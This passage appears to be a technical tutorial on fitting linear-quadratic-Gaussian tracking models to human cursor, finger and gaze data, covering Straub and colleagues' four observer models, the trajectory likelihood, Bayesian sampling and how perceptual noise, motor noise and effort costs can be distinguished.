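Double both costs in the example, to 2 for distance and 4 for effort. The equation for *S* becomes *S*² = 2(*S* + 4), so *S* = 4 and *L* = 4/8, which is still 1/2. Multiplying every cost by the same number multiplies every total by that number, and the cheapest policy remains the cheapest. If *q* is the distance cost, the gain in one dimension is

$$L=\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4c/q}}$$

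and depends only on *c*/*q*. No amount of tracking data could reveal *c* and *q* separately. Straub and colleagues therefore set the distance cost to 1 and estimate *c*.

If one person's *c* is twice another's, the first may find movement twice as unpleasant or care half as much about staying on the target. The value of *c* also depends on the units of *u*. In the worked example *u* is the distance moved in a step, but in the models of Straub and colleagues it is a velocity, so a *c* of 2 means different things in the two. Perceptual noise, by contrast, has a natural scale, because the experimenter knows the size of the target's steps in arcminutes.

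The Kalman gain *K* has the same formula as *L*, with the ratio of perceptual variance to step variance in place of *c*/*q*. A variance ratio of 6/3 = 2 gave *K* = 1/2, just as a cost ratio of 2 gave *L* = 1/2. This is one reason poor sight and reluctance to move are hard to tell apart in a cursor path, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Four models, each with more freedom

Straub and colleagues build up the description of the person in four stages.

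| Model | Free parameters | What the person can have |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | σ | Imperfect sight of the target |
| Optimal actor | σ, σ_p, σ_m | Also imperfect sight of the cursor and an unsteady hand |
| Bounded actor | σ, σ_p, σ_m, *c* | Also a dislike of effort |
| Subjective actor | σ, σ_p, σ_m, *c*, σ_s, σ_v | Also mistaken beliefs about how the target moves |

The *ideal observer* is Bonnen and colleagues' Kalman filter, whose state contains only the target. They assume that the arm, its noise and the mouse act as a fixed filter on the response. The person knows the target's true step size, so σ is the only unknown.

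The *optimal actor* also models the person's hand movements, so its state includes the cursor. The person sees the cursor with noise σ_p and moves it with variability σ_m. Straub and colleagues allow that σ_m may include variability in decisions as well as in muscles. The model has no penalty for effort, so *L* is 1 in the units of the example, and the person tries to put the cursor exactly where they think the target is. They still lag behind the target because their estimate of its position lags.

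The *bounded actor* differs only in that *c* can be greater than zero. The name comes from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which takes account of people's limited mental capacity. The cost may reflect the energy of moving the arm or the mental effort of paying attention, and the model cannot separate the two. When *c* is above zero, the gain falls below 1 and the cursor lags further behind the target.

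The *subjective actor* can be wrong about the target. The target really follows

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\sigma_{rw}\,\epsilon_t$$

but the person believes that it has a velocity *v*, which itself changes at random:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+dt\,v_t+\sigma_s\,\epsilon_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+\sigma_v\,\xi_t$$

Here *dt* is the length of a frame and ξ is another Gaussian random number. The person senses only the target's position, so they have to guess its velocity from successive positions. The parameter σ_s is their belief about the step size, like the 3 in place of 1 in the worked example, and σ_v is how much they think the velocity changes from frame to frame. *K* and *L* come from the person's own matrices, while the target moves according to the true ones.

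A mistaken belief about the step size changes only the estimator, but a belief that the target has a velocity also changes the controller. With the example's costs, and velocity measured per step, the best action becomes half the estimated distance plus all of the estimated velocity, because adding less would leave the cursor trailing a steadily moving target. If the target has no real velocity, the extra movement carries the cursor past it.

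Each model contains the simpler ones as special cases. A subjective actor with σ_v at zero and σ_s equal to the true step size is a bounded actor, and a bounded actor with *c* at zero is an optimal actor. An optimal actor with no cursor noise or action variability behaves like the ideal observer, one frame late. A researcher can therefore fit the subjective actor without assuming that the person holds false beliefs. If the person's beliefs are accurate, the estimates should be close to the simpler model's values.

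The same equations also suit targets that do not follow a plain random walk. In the gaze experiment of Knöll and colleagues, the moving point tended to drift back towards the centre of the screen. To model this, Straub and colleagues made the target's velocity depend on its position, as if a spring were pulling it back, and set the noise about the direction of gaze to zero. The dynamics remained linear, so the method for finding *K* and *L* did not change. All four models assume that the person follows one changing quantity. *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments* describes a simpler model for people who have to attend to two.

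### What the LQG form leaves out

A constant σ is reasonable for the position of a blob but not for quantities that obey *Weber's law*, under which the error grows in proportion to the quantity. Someone who can tell 10 dots from 12 cannot tell 100 from 102. Movements also become more variable as the command to the muscles gets stronger.

In 2005 Todorov extended the LQG model to include both kinds of noise, and noise in the estimate itself. The separation principle does not hold in the extended model. If larger movements are less reliable, the person has a reason to make smaller ones even if they don't mind effort. For example, if the random error in each movement is half the size of the movement, someone who sees the cursor perfectly and doesn't mind effort should close only 80% of the estimated distance. Fitting an ordinary bounded actor to this person's movements would wrongly give them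 an effort cost.

Todorov's method computes the best *K* for a given *L*, then the best *L* for that *K*, and repeats until neither changes. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, used it to infer costs from movements. In their examples they estimated only the costs and took the noise and the dynamics as known, because movement researchers often have good models of both. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, estimated the noise as well. In simulations, their fitted agents reproduced the mean and variance of the original movements. *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* identifies a flaw in Todorov's derivation, which assumes that the estimates are unbiased when they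 are biased. Schultheis and colleagues take their gains from Todorov's method, so the flaw may affect their inferred costs too.

The four tracking models also contain no reaction time. Straub and colleagues instead shift each person's responses 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, earlier before fitting. They found that building the delay into the agent's state made no appreciable difference to the fits. The shift should do little harm if the person believes the target moves in a random walk, because their best guess about where it is now is where it was 200 milliseconds ago. Someone who believes the target has a velocity ought to extrapolate over the delay, so a model without the delay may misjudge how strong that belief is.

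The models also leave out the muscles. A person can stiffen their arm without moving it by tensing opposing muscles at once, which is called *co-contraction*. A stiff arm resists a disturbance immediately, before any signal has reached the brain. In an LQG model, the action can push the arm but cannot change how the arm responds to being pushed, because *A* and *B* are fixed. If a person tensed their arm while tracking, the fitted action variability would probably be low, and the fitted cost of movement perhaps high.

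Berret and Jean (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, allow for both delay and stiffness. Their agent plans its muscle commands in advance and corrects them in proportion to the gap between the state it estimates and the state the plan predicts. They model delay by making the sensed position catch up gradually with the real one, in about 50 milliseconds for the sense of limb position and 100 for vision. They then use approximate equations for the mean and variance of the movement to turn the stochastic problem into a deterministic optimisation. The approximation requires the disturbances to be small and nearly Gaussian.

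Berret and Jean applied the method to a person holding their forearm for five seconds in an upright position from which it tends to fall. The difference between the activities of two opposing muscles turns the joint, and their sum stiffens it. As they increased the sensory delays, the best policy relied more on stiffness and less on correction. The level of sensory noise also altered the policy considerably. In an LQG model, noise and delay would change the person's estimates but not the rule for acting on them.

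Berret and Jean choose the noise, delays and costs, then compute the best movements. Inferring these values from recorded movements would require repeating the optimisation for every candidate set, whereas for an LQG tracker, solving the two Riccati equations gives *K* and *L* almost at once.

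## Computing the likelihood and fitting the parameters

Once the researcher has *K* and *L*, they know how a person with given noises, costs and beliefs would track a target. They can then calculate the *trajectory likelihood*, which is the probability that such a person would produce the recorded cursor path. They calculate it for many candidate values of θ and favour those that make the recorded path most probable.

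### Estimating the person's estimate

The researcher can't score each frame of a cursor path separately, as they would score the answers in a forced-choice task. The person's estimate of the target at frame 500 contains traces of what they sensed on all 499 frames before it. This is no trouble for the person, because the Kalman filter needs only their last estimate and their new sensation. The researcher has neither, and has to use the whole recording up to that frame, since earlier movements are clues to where the person thought the target was. Every factor in the likelihood therefore looks back to the start of the trial:

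$$p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)=p(x_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta)$$

Here *x*₁:ₜ stands for the positions of the target and the cursor from frame 1 to frame *t*. Averaging directly over everything the person might have sensed in a trial of 1,200 frames would require an integral in more than a thousand dimensions. Straub and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running guess of the person's estimate, with a margin of error, which summarises everything in the past that matters for predicting the next movement.

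The person from the last section has *K* = 1/3 and *L* = 1/2, sees the cursor perfectly and has a perceptual noise variance of 6, while the target's steps have a variance of 1. If their hand were perfectly steady, the researcher could work out their estimate exactly by doubling each movement. Suppose instead that their hand has action variability with a variance of 3/4, the cursor is at 0, and the researcher's guess of where the person places the target has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The researcher expects a movement of half of 4, which is 2. The variance of that prediction is ¼ × 1 from the uncertain guess plus ¾ from the hand, for a total of 1.

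The person moves 3. A Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1 has a density of 0.24 at 3, which is this frame's contribution to the likelihood. The movement was longer than expected, which suggests that the person thought the target was farther away than the guess of 4. The guess should rise by half the difference between the actual and expected movements, to 4.5, and its variance falls to 3/4.

The target then steps to 6. The researcher knows this, but the person senses the position with some error and moves their estimate a third of the way toward what they sense. The researcher's new guess of that estimate is 4.5 + (6 − 4.5)/3 = 5. Its variance is again 1, the sum of (2/3)² × 3/4 from the old guess and (1/3)² × 6 from the new sensory error. The cursor is at 3, so the next movement should be about 1, and the cycle repeats.

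A candidate with *K* = 1/2 would have moved the guess further towards 6, predicted a longer movement and given the same path a different score. The difference on a single frame is tiny, but such differences add up over the 1,200 frames of a 20-second trial. The full likelihood also contains the probability of the target's steps, which is the same for every θ and so doesn't affect which θ fits best.

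### The general calculation

The same steps work for any LQG model. The researcher stacks the true state and the person's estimate into one long vector *z*, then substitutes the person's control rule and Kalman filter into the equations for how the state changes:

$$z_t=\begin{bmatrix}x_t\\ \hat{x}_t\end{bmatrix}=F z_{t-1}+G\begin{bmatrix}\epsilon_t\\ \eta_t\end{bmatrix}$$

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}A & -BL\\ KCA & A-BL-KCA\end{bmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}V & 0\\ KCV & KW\end{bmatrix}$$

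The top row of *F* gives the next state of the world, which depends on the current state and, through the person's movements, on their estimate of it. The bottom row gives the next estimate, which depends on the current estimate and, through the senses, on the state of the world. The sensations *y* no longer appear, only their noise η. In 2011 the roboticists Jur van den Berg, Pieter Abbeel and Ken Goldberg described states and estimates jointly in this way to predict where a robot might end up before it set off. Straub and colleagues apply the idea to behaviour that has already happened.

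Individual positions still depend on the whole past, but *z* depends only on the previous *z*. Before frame *t*, the researcher's knowledge of *z* is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Write μˣ and Σˣˣ for the parts that concern the true state, and Σ·ˣ for the columns of Σ that relate everything to the true state. When the researcher looks up the recorded *x* for that frame, they update:

$$\mu_{t+1}=F\left[\mu_t+\Sigma_t^{\cdot x}\left(\Sigma_t^{xx}\right)^{-1}\left(x_t-\mu_t^{x}\right)\right]$$

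$$\Sigma_{t+1}=F\left[\Sigma_t-\Sigma_t^{\cdot x}\left(\Sigma_t^{xx}\right)^{-1}\Sigma_t^{x\cdot}\right]F^{\top}+GG^{\top}$$

The brackets *condition* on the recording: they replace what the researcher expected of *x* with what happened, and revise the guess about the person's estimate to match. *F* and *G* then move everything on by a frame. To score the frame, the researcher *marginalises*, which means averaging over the part they cannot see. For a Gaussian this only requires crossing out the rows and columns that belong to the person's estimate. What remains is a Gaussian for *x*, and the log-likelihood is a sum over frames:

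$$\log p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_t;\,\mu_t^{x},\,\Sigma_t^{xx}\right)$$

This is a Kalman filter, with the researcher as the observer and the person's estimate as the hidden target. The ideal-observer model assumes that the cursor sits exactly at the person's estimate, so nothing is hidden and the researcher conditions on both.

### Where the person's mistakes enter

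A person with false beliefs predicts with one set of matrices while the world runs on another. Straub and colleagues keep the two apart in *F* and *G*. With the subscripts φ for what really happens and θ for what the person believes, they become

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}A_\varphi & -B_\varphi L\\ KC_\varphi A_\varphi & A_\theta-B_\theta L-KC_\theta A_\theta\end{bmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}V_\varphi & 0\\ KC_\varphi V_\varphi & KW\end{bmatrix}$$

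The person's beliefs appear in the bottom right corner of *F*, where the person carries their estimate forward, and inside *K* and *L*, which the researcher computes entirely from the matrices that describe those beliefs. All other terms take their true values. This form holds only if the person is right about how their own movements change what they see, which all four tracking models assume. *W* has no subscript because those models also assume that people know how noisy their own senses are.

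The estimate can include things that do not exist. The subjective actor estimates a velocity, so its *z* has five entries: the two real positions and the person's estimates of the target, the cursor and the imaginary velocity.

One of the paper's reviewers asked how anyone could recover the perceptual noise σ from a person who is wrong about the target's step size, since many pairs of the two give the same Kalman gain. A person with a noise variance of 6 who believes in a step variance of 3 has *K* = 1/2, and so does a person with a noise variance of 2 who correctly believes in a step variance of 1. Straub and colleagues replied that the noise in the sensations depends on σ and not on the belief, as the entry *KW* in *G* shows. On each frame, both people move their estimate halfway towards the new observation, but sensory error adds a variance of (1/2)² × 6 = 1.5 to the first person's estimate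 and only 0.5 to the second person's. The first person's estimate is therefore more jittery, which has a detectable effect on the cursor path.

### Priors, gradients and samples

The researcher could simply pick the θ with the highest likelihood. Straub and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to compute a *posterior*, a probability distribution over θ that shows how uncertain each estimate is:

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:T})\propto p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

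The last term is the prior, which describes the parameter values the researcher thinks plausible before seeing the recording. It is separate from the person's own expectations about the target, which are part of θ. Straub and colleagues chose half-Cauchy distributions, which allow only positive values and put half of their probability below a chosen scale. Their long tails let an estimate rise easily if the data support a higher value. The scale was 50 for σ, 25 for the noise in seeing the cursor, 0.5 for action variability and 1 for the control cost. To check these choices, they simulated trackers with parameters drawn from the priors and confirmed that the cross-correlograms looked reasonable.

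With half a dozen parameters or more, the researcher cannot try every combination on a grid. They need the gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives a direction in which a small change in θ improves the fit. Straub and colleagues wrote their program in JAX, a Python library for *automatic differentiation*. JAX breaks the calculation into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each, so it returns exact derivatives even though the likelihood is computed in a loop over a thousand frames.

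They then draw samples from the posterior by *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats the posterior as a landscape whose valleys are the probable values of θ. The program gives a frictionless ball a random push, follows its path using the gradient and records where it ends up. Over many repetitions, the ball visits each region in proportion to its probability. If the paths are too short, the ball barely explores, and if they are too long, it rolls back to where it started. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced a method that ends each path when the ball begins to turn back, so nobody has to choose the length by hand. Straub and colleagues used this sampler and kept 30,000 samples for each simulated data set in their main test. The estimate is the average of the samples, and the credible interval is the range that holds the middle 95%.

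### Choosing between the four models

A model with more parameters can nearly always fit a recording more closely, so a researcher needs some allowance for flexibility when comparing the ideal observer with the subjective actor. Straub and colleagues use the *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new trials from the same person. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry discuss it in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015). On a log scale, where higher is better, it is

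$$\text{WAIC}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(x_i\mid\theta_s)\right)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}_{s}\left[\log p(x_i\mid\theta_s)\right]$$

where θₛ is one of *S* posterior samples and *xᵢ* is a whole trial. The first sum measures fit. The second is the penalty, which grows when the samples disagree about how probable a trial was, as they do when a model has parameters that the data hardly constrain. The researcher can convert the scores into *Akaike weights*, which sum to one across the models and express their relative support.

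WAIC requires independent data points, so each point is a trial rather than a frame. Within a trial, the likelihood also treats the noise on each frame as independent, although an unsteady hand that has drifted left is probably still slightly to the left a sixtieth of a second later. If so, the calculation counts the same evidence more than once. In response to a reviewer, Straub and colleagues accept that this might inflate the WAIC values, but argue that it should not systematically favour one model over another. They also expect the independence assumption to cause more problems at higher frame rates.

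Their argument supports the ranking of the models more than the size of the gaps between them. Suppose two models have weights of 0.98 and 0.02, or odds of 49 to 1. If ten neighbouring frames carried only as much evidence as one, the odds would shrink to about 1.5 to 1.

### Tests on simulated trackers

Before fitting human data, Straub and colleagues tested whether the procedure recovers known parameters. They drew 200 sets of parameters at random from wide ranges (σ, for example, ran from 0.5 to 100), simulated a subjective actor with each set and fitted the same model to the simulated data. Each trial lasted 720 frames, or 12 seconds. Ten trials, or two minutes of tracking, gave the interval for σ mentioned earlier, 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 for 800 forced-choice trials.

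The comparison assumes that the fitted model is the right one, and another simulation tested what happens when it isn't. Straub and colleagues generated tracking data from bounded and subjective actors with σ fixed at 6 and 20 different combinations of control cost and action variability, then fitted all four models to each data set. The bounded and subjective actors gave estimates scattered around the true σ, and whichever of the two had generated the data did best. The optimal actor overestimated σ because it has no effort cost, so a sluggish cursor could be explained only by poor sight. The Kalman filter, which also lacks action variability, overestimated σ by more. Either of these models could give a very narrow interval that excluded the true σ, and more tracking data would not help. WAIC picked the right model every time, but the right model was always among the four.

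### The three people who followed the blob

Straub and colleagues then refitted the blob-tracking recordings that Bonnen and colleagues made in 2015. They gave each person a separate σ for each of the six blob widths, but only one control cost, one action variability and one level of noise for seeing the cursor, because the width of the blob should not affect those. The trials with easy-to-see blobs therefore also help to estimate these shared parameters.

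To compare the results with the forced-choice thresholds, they had to put both on the same footing. They divided the spread of the forced-choice curve by √2, since each answer compares two displays, and multiplied it by √15, since each display lasted 15 frames and the tracking σ describes one. On this basis the tracking σ was larger than the forced-choice value under every model:

| | Kalman filter | Subjective actor |
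|---|---|---|
| Average ratio to forced choice, five more visible blobs | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| Ratio for the faintest blob | 5.87 | 4.40 |
| Correlation between simulated and real cross-correlograms | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The ratios in the original paper were half as large, which made the agreement look much better than it is, because the code multiplied the forced-choice values by √2 instead of dividing by it (Straub and Rothkopf, 2024, *Correction*). The correction does not change the tracking fits, so allowing for effort, an unsteady hand and false beliefs still lowers σ by about 30%, but leaves it more than twice the forced-choice value. In the simulations, two minutes of tracking were enough to estimate σ to within about 30%, so the remaining gap is much too large to be sampling error. Either the model of tracking or the conversion is wrong.

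The conversion is a plausible source of error. Its factor of √15, about 3.9, assumes that people combine the 15 frames perfectly. When Bonnen and colleagues varied the length of the displays, the threshold for a single frame was only about twice that for fifteen. With a factor of 2, the ratios for the more visible blobs would be about 6.7 for the Kalman filter and 4.6 for the subjective actor. The subjective actor's advantage over the Kalman filter would be the same, because both models' estimates are divided by the same thresholds. The extra gap for the faintest blob is a separate problem, discussed in the next section.

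The cross-correlograms are a useful check because the models are not fitted to them directly. Straub and colleagues simulated 20 trials from each fitted model and compared the shape of the response with the real one, and the subjective actor came much closer. In the WAIC comparison, its Akaike weight was above 0.98 for all three people, while the Kalman filter's was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The Kalman filter would still rank lower after a heavy discount for overlapping evidence between frames. The evidence for false beliefs is weaker than the evidence for effort, since most of the improvement came from adding the control cost rather than subjective beliefs.

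Two of the three people seemed to expect the blob to have a velocity, which is puzzling because all three were authors of the 2015 paper and presumably knew that it moved in a random walk. If the fit is right, their visual and motor systems acted on the belief in θ even though they would not have defended it as an opinion. Alternatively, the velocity parameter may make up for something else that the model lacks.

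### Finger and gaze recordings

In the second data set, three people pointed a finger at a moving target whose random steps came in five sizes. The subjective actor had the best WAIC for two of the people. The bounded actor did better for the third, so a correct model of the target was apparently enough to explain how that person moved.

Straub and colleagues also fitted each model to four of the five step sizes and used it to predict the fifth. The subjective actor predicted best in every case except one step size for one person. Its estimates of σ also varied least when the omitted step size changed, with a standard deviation of 0.25 arcminutes, compared with 0.52 for the Kalman filter and 0.60 for the basic LQG model. This is good evidence for the subjective actor because step size did not affect the target's visibility, so it should not affect a sound estimate of σ.

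For the gaze recordings of one human, two macaques and a marmoset, horizontal and vertical movements were fitted separately. The models with a control cost again did better than those without one, and WAIC favoured the subjective actor. An eye weighs a few grams, so the energy needed to move it probably does not explain this cost. The cost may be partly mental effort, or may stand for the natural sluggishness of eye movements, which these models do not describe. A Kalman filter without a motor component can also fit gaze well. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* compared its estimates of noise in perceived speed with those from earlier judgement experiments, and found no significant overestimation. It suggests that motor noise may have mattered less in its task because the target's velocity was predictable, unlike that of a random walk.

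### Noise that grows with the signal

All of this requires the noise to have a constant size. If the error in a movement grows with the movement, the researcher's exact calculation no longer works. The size of the error then depends on the person's estimate, which is uncertain, so the error is a product of two Gaussian quantities and is not Gaussian.

Schultheis and colleagues deal with this by *moment matching*: they calculate the true mean and variance of the product, then treat it as a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Suppose the researcher expects an intended movement of 2, with a variance of 1/4, and the random error has a standard deviation half the size of the intended movement. The error then has a variance of ¼ × (2² + ¼) = 1.06, and the movement as a whole has a variance of 1.31. The approximation ignores the slight lopsidedness of the real distribution, which arises because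 longer intended movements bring larger errors. The cycle of predicting, scoring and revising then continues as before.

Finding the gains is slower, because every candidate θ requires running Todorov's iterative procedure, which takes about a second on an ordinary computer for a simple reaching task. At that speed, 30,000 samples would take over eight hours even if each needed only one evaluation, and Hamiltonian sampling needs several per sample. Schultheis and colleagues therefore look for the single most likely θ, using an optimiser that does not need gradients.

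In a test on simulated reaches with one joint, the method estimated the costs of velocity and acceleration at the end of the movement and of effort throughout. With 100 reaches, the typical error of the estimates on a logarithmic scale was 0.027. Fitting an ordinary LQG model to the same movements gave an error of 1.766. Giving that model constant noise of the correct average size, which a researcher with real data would not know, reduced the error to 0.702. If the logarithms are natural, these are errors of about 3%, a factor of nearly six and a factor of two. So a researcher who ignores the way noise grows can get the costs badly wrong even with the correct average noise. The method also recovered costs accurately in 2,000 randomly generated control problems.

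Schultheis and colleagues then fitted the reaches of a rhesus monkey that moved its hand from the centre to a target and held it there for a reward. The recording contained only hand positions, so they extended the likelihood to cases where the researcher, like the monkey, observes only part of the state, and treated velocity and acceleration as hidden. Simulated reaches with the fitted costs looked convincingly like the monkey's. They did not numerically compare the model with a rival for these data, and they assumed the dynamics and noise, so the result shows that the method can be applied to real movements but gives little evidence about whether the fitted costs are the monkey's own.

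### Software and newer work

The Python package lqg contains the code for the tracking models. Straub has changed the package substantially since version 0.1.9, so in the accompanying notes, *Inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, he recommends installing that version to use the method as published. The code for noise that grows with the signal is separate. The recordings from 2015 and the gaze data are public, so a reader can repeat most of the fits described here.

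A likelihood that is quick to compute is a considerable advantage, because the usual way of inferring costs from movement searches over cost weights and solves a whole optimal control problem at every step. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this often takes several days. It also questions whether one fixed set of weights can describe a reach. The models above assume fixed weights for tracking, although a person's willingness to make an effort might also change over twenty seconds of tracking.

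Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, extend the likelihood to nonlinear tasks by approximating them as linear around each moment (described in a later section). *Study protocol TransTAM* proposes using the fitted parameters to study emotional disorders. It cites earlier findings that anxious people move less variably and that people with major depression are more averse to physical effort. A few minutes of tracking could in principle measure both movement variability and aversion to effort, if the fit can distinguish them from poor sight.

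## Separating perceptual noise, motor noise and effort

Perceptual noise, motor noise and a dislike of effort can affect a cursor's path in similar ways. In the simplest tracking model, one can calculate exactly how similar their effects are and which features of a recording distinguish them.

### Two filters in series

Take the one-dimensional tracker of the earlier sections, who sees the cursor exactly. On each step they update their estimate of the target and then move the cursor, whose position is *g*:

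$$\hat{x}_t=(1-K)\,\hat{x}_{t-1}+K\,y_t$$

$$g_{t+1}=(1-L)\,g_t+L\,\hat{x}_t+\sigma_m\zeta_t$$

Here *y* is the target's position plus the eye's error, and the last term is the hand's error. In both lines, the new value is a weighted average of the old value and an input. Engineers call this a *low-pass filter* because it follows slow changes and smooths out fast ones. The output of the *K* filter is the input of the *L* filter, so the two are in series.

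Now suppose the target jumps by 1 and stays there, and average the person's response over many such jumps. The errors of eye and hand average to zero. The estimate covers the distance in shrinking instalments, first *K*, then *K*(1 − *K*), then *K*(1 − *K*)², and so on. The cursor follows each of these in instalments of its own, *L*, *L*(1 − *L*), *L*(1 − *L*)². Adding up everything that reaches the cursor on the *n*th step after the jump gives

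$$h_n=KL\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}(1-K)^{j}(1-L)^{\,n-1-j}$$

Swapping *K* and *L* reverses the order of the terms in the sum, so *h* stays the same. Because the steps of a random walk are independent, *h* is also the shape of the cross-correlogram.

Two people can therefore respond identically on average for opposite reasons. Let the target's steps have a variance of 1:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
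| Perceptual variance | 2 | 6 |
| Control cost *c* | 6 | 2 |
| Kalman gain *K* | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Control gain *L* | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agent B is the person from the earlier examples. Agent A sees more precisely and dislikes effort more. After a jump, both move the cursor 17% of the way on the first step, then 19%, 17% and 14% on the next three. The average delay is four steps for both, including the one step an action takes to have its effect. For agent A, estimation adds one step and reluctance to move adds two. For agent B, estimation adds two steps and reluctance to move adds one.

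The average response gives the total delay but very little information about how it divides. The average response of someone whose gains were both 0.41 would differ from those of A and B by less than half a percent of the jump at every step.

### What the timing of the errors adds

The researcher knows the target's path, so they can subtract the average response to it from the cursor's movement, leaving only the part caused by noise. Perceptual errors pass through both filters along with the target signal, which multiplies their variance by the sum of the squares of *h*, here 2/15. The noise-driven part of the cursor's position therefore has a variance of 0.27 for A and 0.80 for B. If neither had any motor noise, these variances would be enough to tell them apart.

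Motor noise can make up the difference. The person sees where the cursor went and corrects a fraction *L* of the error on each step, so motor errors pass through only the *L* filter. For A, this filter multiplies their variance by 1.8. If A's action variance (σ_m squared) is 0.30, motor noise contributes 0.53 and the total rises to 0.80. The two agents then have the same average response and the same typical distance from the target.

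The errors still differ in how they change over time. Two filters have smoothed the eye's errors and only one has smoothed the hand's, so A's cursor is more jittery. The *lag-one autocorrelation*, which measures how closely the noise-driven part of the error on one step resembles that on the step before, is about 0.74 for A and 0.88 for B. Both cursors stray equally far, but noise shifts A's by about 0.65 per step and B's by about 0.45.

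The jitter would affect the height of the cross-correlogram, because the formula divides by the spread of the cursor's velocity. The peak is 0.26 for A and 0.34 for B. If A's action variance were 0.11 instead of 0.30, the cross-correlograms would be identical, but the typical distance from the target would differ. Some version of A can match B on either the cross-correlogram or the typical distance, but no version matches on both.

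The trajectory likelihood scores each frame given all earlier frames, so it uses the correlations at every lag. Straub and colleagues made essentially this point when a reviewer suggested that perceptual noise, cursor noise and action variability should all have similar effects on performance. They replied that the fit uses whole trajectories and that the parameters interact differently at each time step.

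Their answer holds in general, with exceptions. If A's action variance is 2/3 and B's is 1/2, the noise-driven parts have the same variance and the same autocorrelation at every lag. Because everything in the model is Gaussian, every recording then has the same likelihood under A as under B, so no amount of tracking this target could tell them apart. For each pair of unequal gains, this happens at only one action variance, (1 − *L*) times the variance of the target's steps. An exact coincidence is therefore unlikely, but if a person's values lie near it, telling the two explanations apart will take a great deal of data.

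### Changing the contrast and holding the rest fixed

The best remedy is to show the same person blobs that are easier and harder to see. Suppose a fainter blob raises agent A's perceptual variance from 2 to 12. *K* falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but *L* remains 1/3 because it depends only on the control cost. The researcher can recover the two filter rates but cannot tell which is which. The rates are 1/2 and 1/3 for the clear blob and 1/4 and 1/3 for the faint one, so the rate that appears both times, 1/3, must be the control gain. Agent B could not produce the second pair, because its control gain is 1/2.

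Straub and colleagues assumed that the control cost and action variability were the same for all blobs, which they describe as reasonable "to a first approximation". This assumption matters because a model that let every parameter vary with every blob would be more flexible but would lose the comparison across blobs that separates the gains.

### Measuring one source of noise separately

The forced-choice test described earlier gives a second estimate of perceptual noise. A's σ is 1.4 and B's is 2.4, a ratio of 1.7, which the test can easily detect. But even under the best tracking model, the unexplained gap between the two tasks' noise estimates is larger than that ratio, so an absolute threshold cannot be used to tell the agents apart. It is safer to use the forced-choice data for the relative change in σ from blob to blob and leave the overall scale free.

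If the person holds the cursor on a bright target that does not move, perceptual noise is close to zero and almost all the wobble comes from the hand. For the two agents that no tracking data could separate, A's wobble would have a variance of 1.2 and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.67, and B's would have a variance of 0.67 and an autocorrelation of 0.50. The variance and autocorrelation are enough to find both *L* and the action variance. The test assumes that people correct small errors on a still target as diligently as they do while tracking, which may well be false.

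### Looking at the parameters together

The joint posterior shows how the parameters trade off against each other, which a separate interval for each parameter hides. Straub and colleagues simulated a subjective actor with a σ of 6, a cursor noise of 3, an action variability of 0.5 and a control cost of 0.5, and plotted the posterior for each pair of parameters. The plots showed strong correlations, including a positive one between action variability and control cost. The indistinguishable agents fit this pattern, since A has both higher action variability and a higher control cost, with lower perceptual noise to compensate.

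In their reply, Straub and colleagues warned against reading such a correlation as a general rate at which action variability can be traded for cost. Most of the posterior for action variability lay between 0.48 and 0.52, and the relation with cost held only within that narrow range. They also regard it as an advantage of the Bayesian approach that it shows these correlations, because a method that returned only the best-fitting values would not show them.

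That is right for the simulated data they plotted. With less favourable data, the posterior may be a long curved ridge, or two separate hills, one for each assignment of the gains. A sampler that starts on one hill may never cross to the other, and will then return a narrow interval with no sign that it missed the second hill. A researcher can guard against this by starting several runs from different places, including one with *K* and *L* exchanged. If the runs find both hills, the average of their samples might describe an agent that fits the data worse than agents from either hill.

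### Testing recovery where it matters

The parameter-recovery test in the previous section gave intervals averaged over wide ranges of parameters, but the example shows that recovery is much worse for some parameter values than for others. A researcher who has fitted a real person should therefore simulate a tracker with that person's estimated values, using the same blobs, target steps and number of trials, and fit the simulated recording. They should then repeat this with the gains exchanged. If both fits return the right assignment, there is some reason to trust the person's estimates. If not, the experiment needs another contrast level or a different step size before anyone interprets the control cost.

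All this assumes that the person knows how the target moves. A false belief about its steps changes *K* even if their eyesight stays the same. The next section covers how beliefs can be confused with costs.

### Why the faintest blob doesn't fit

The ratio of tracking σ to forced-choice σ was almost twice as high for the faintest of the six blobs as for the others. Straub and colleagues did not find this excess when they fitted simulated data, so they suspect that all four models omit a process that affects people at low contrast.

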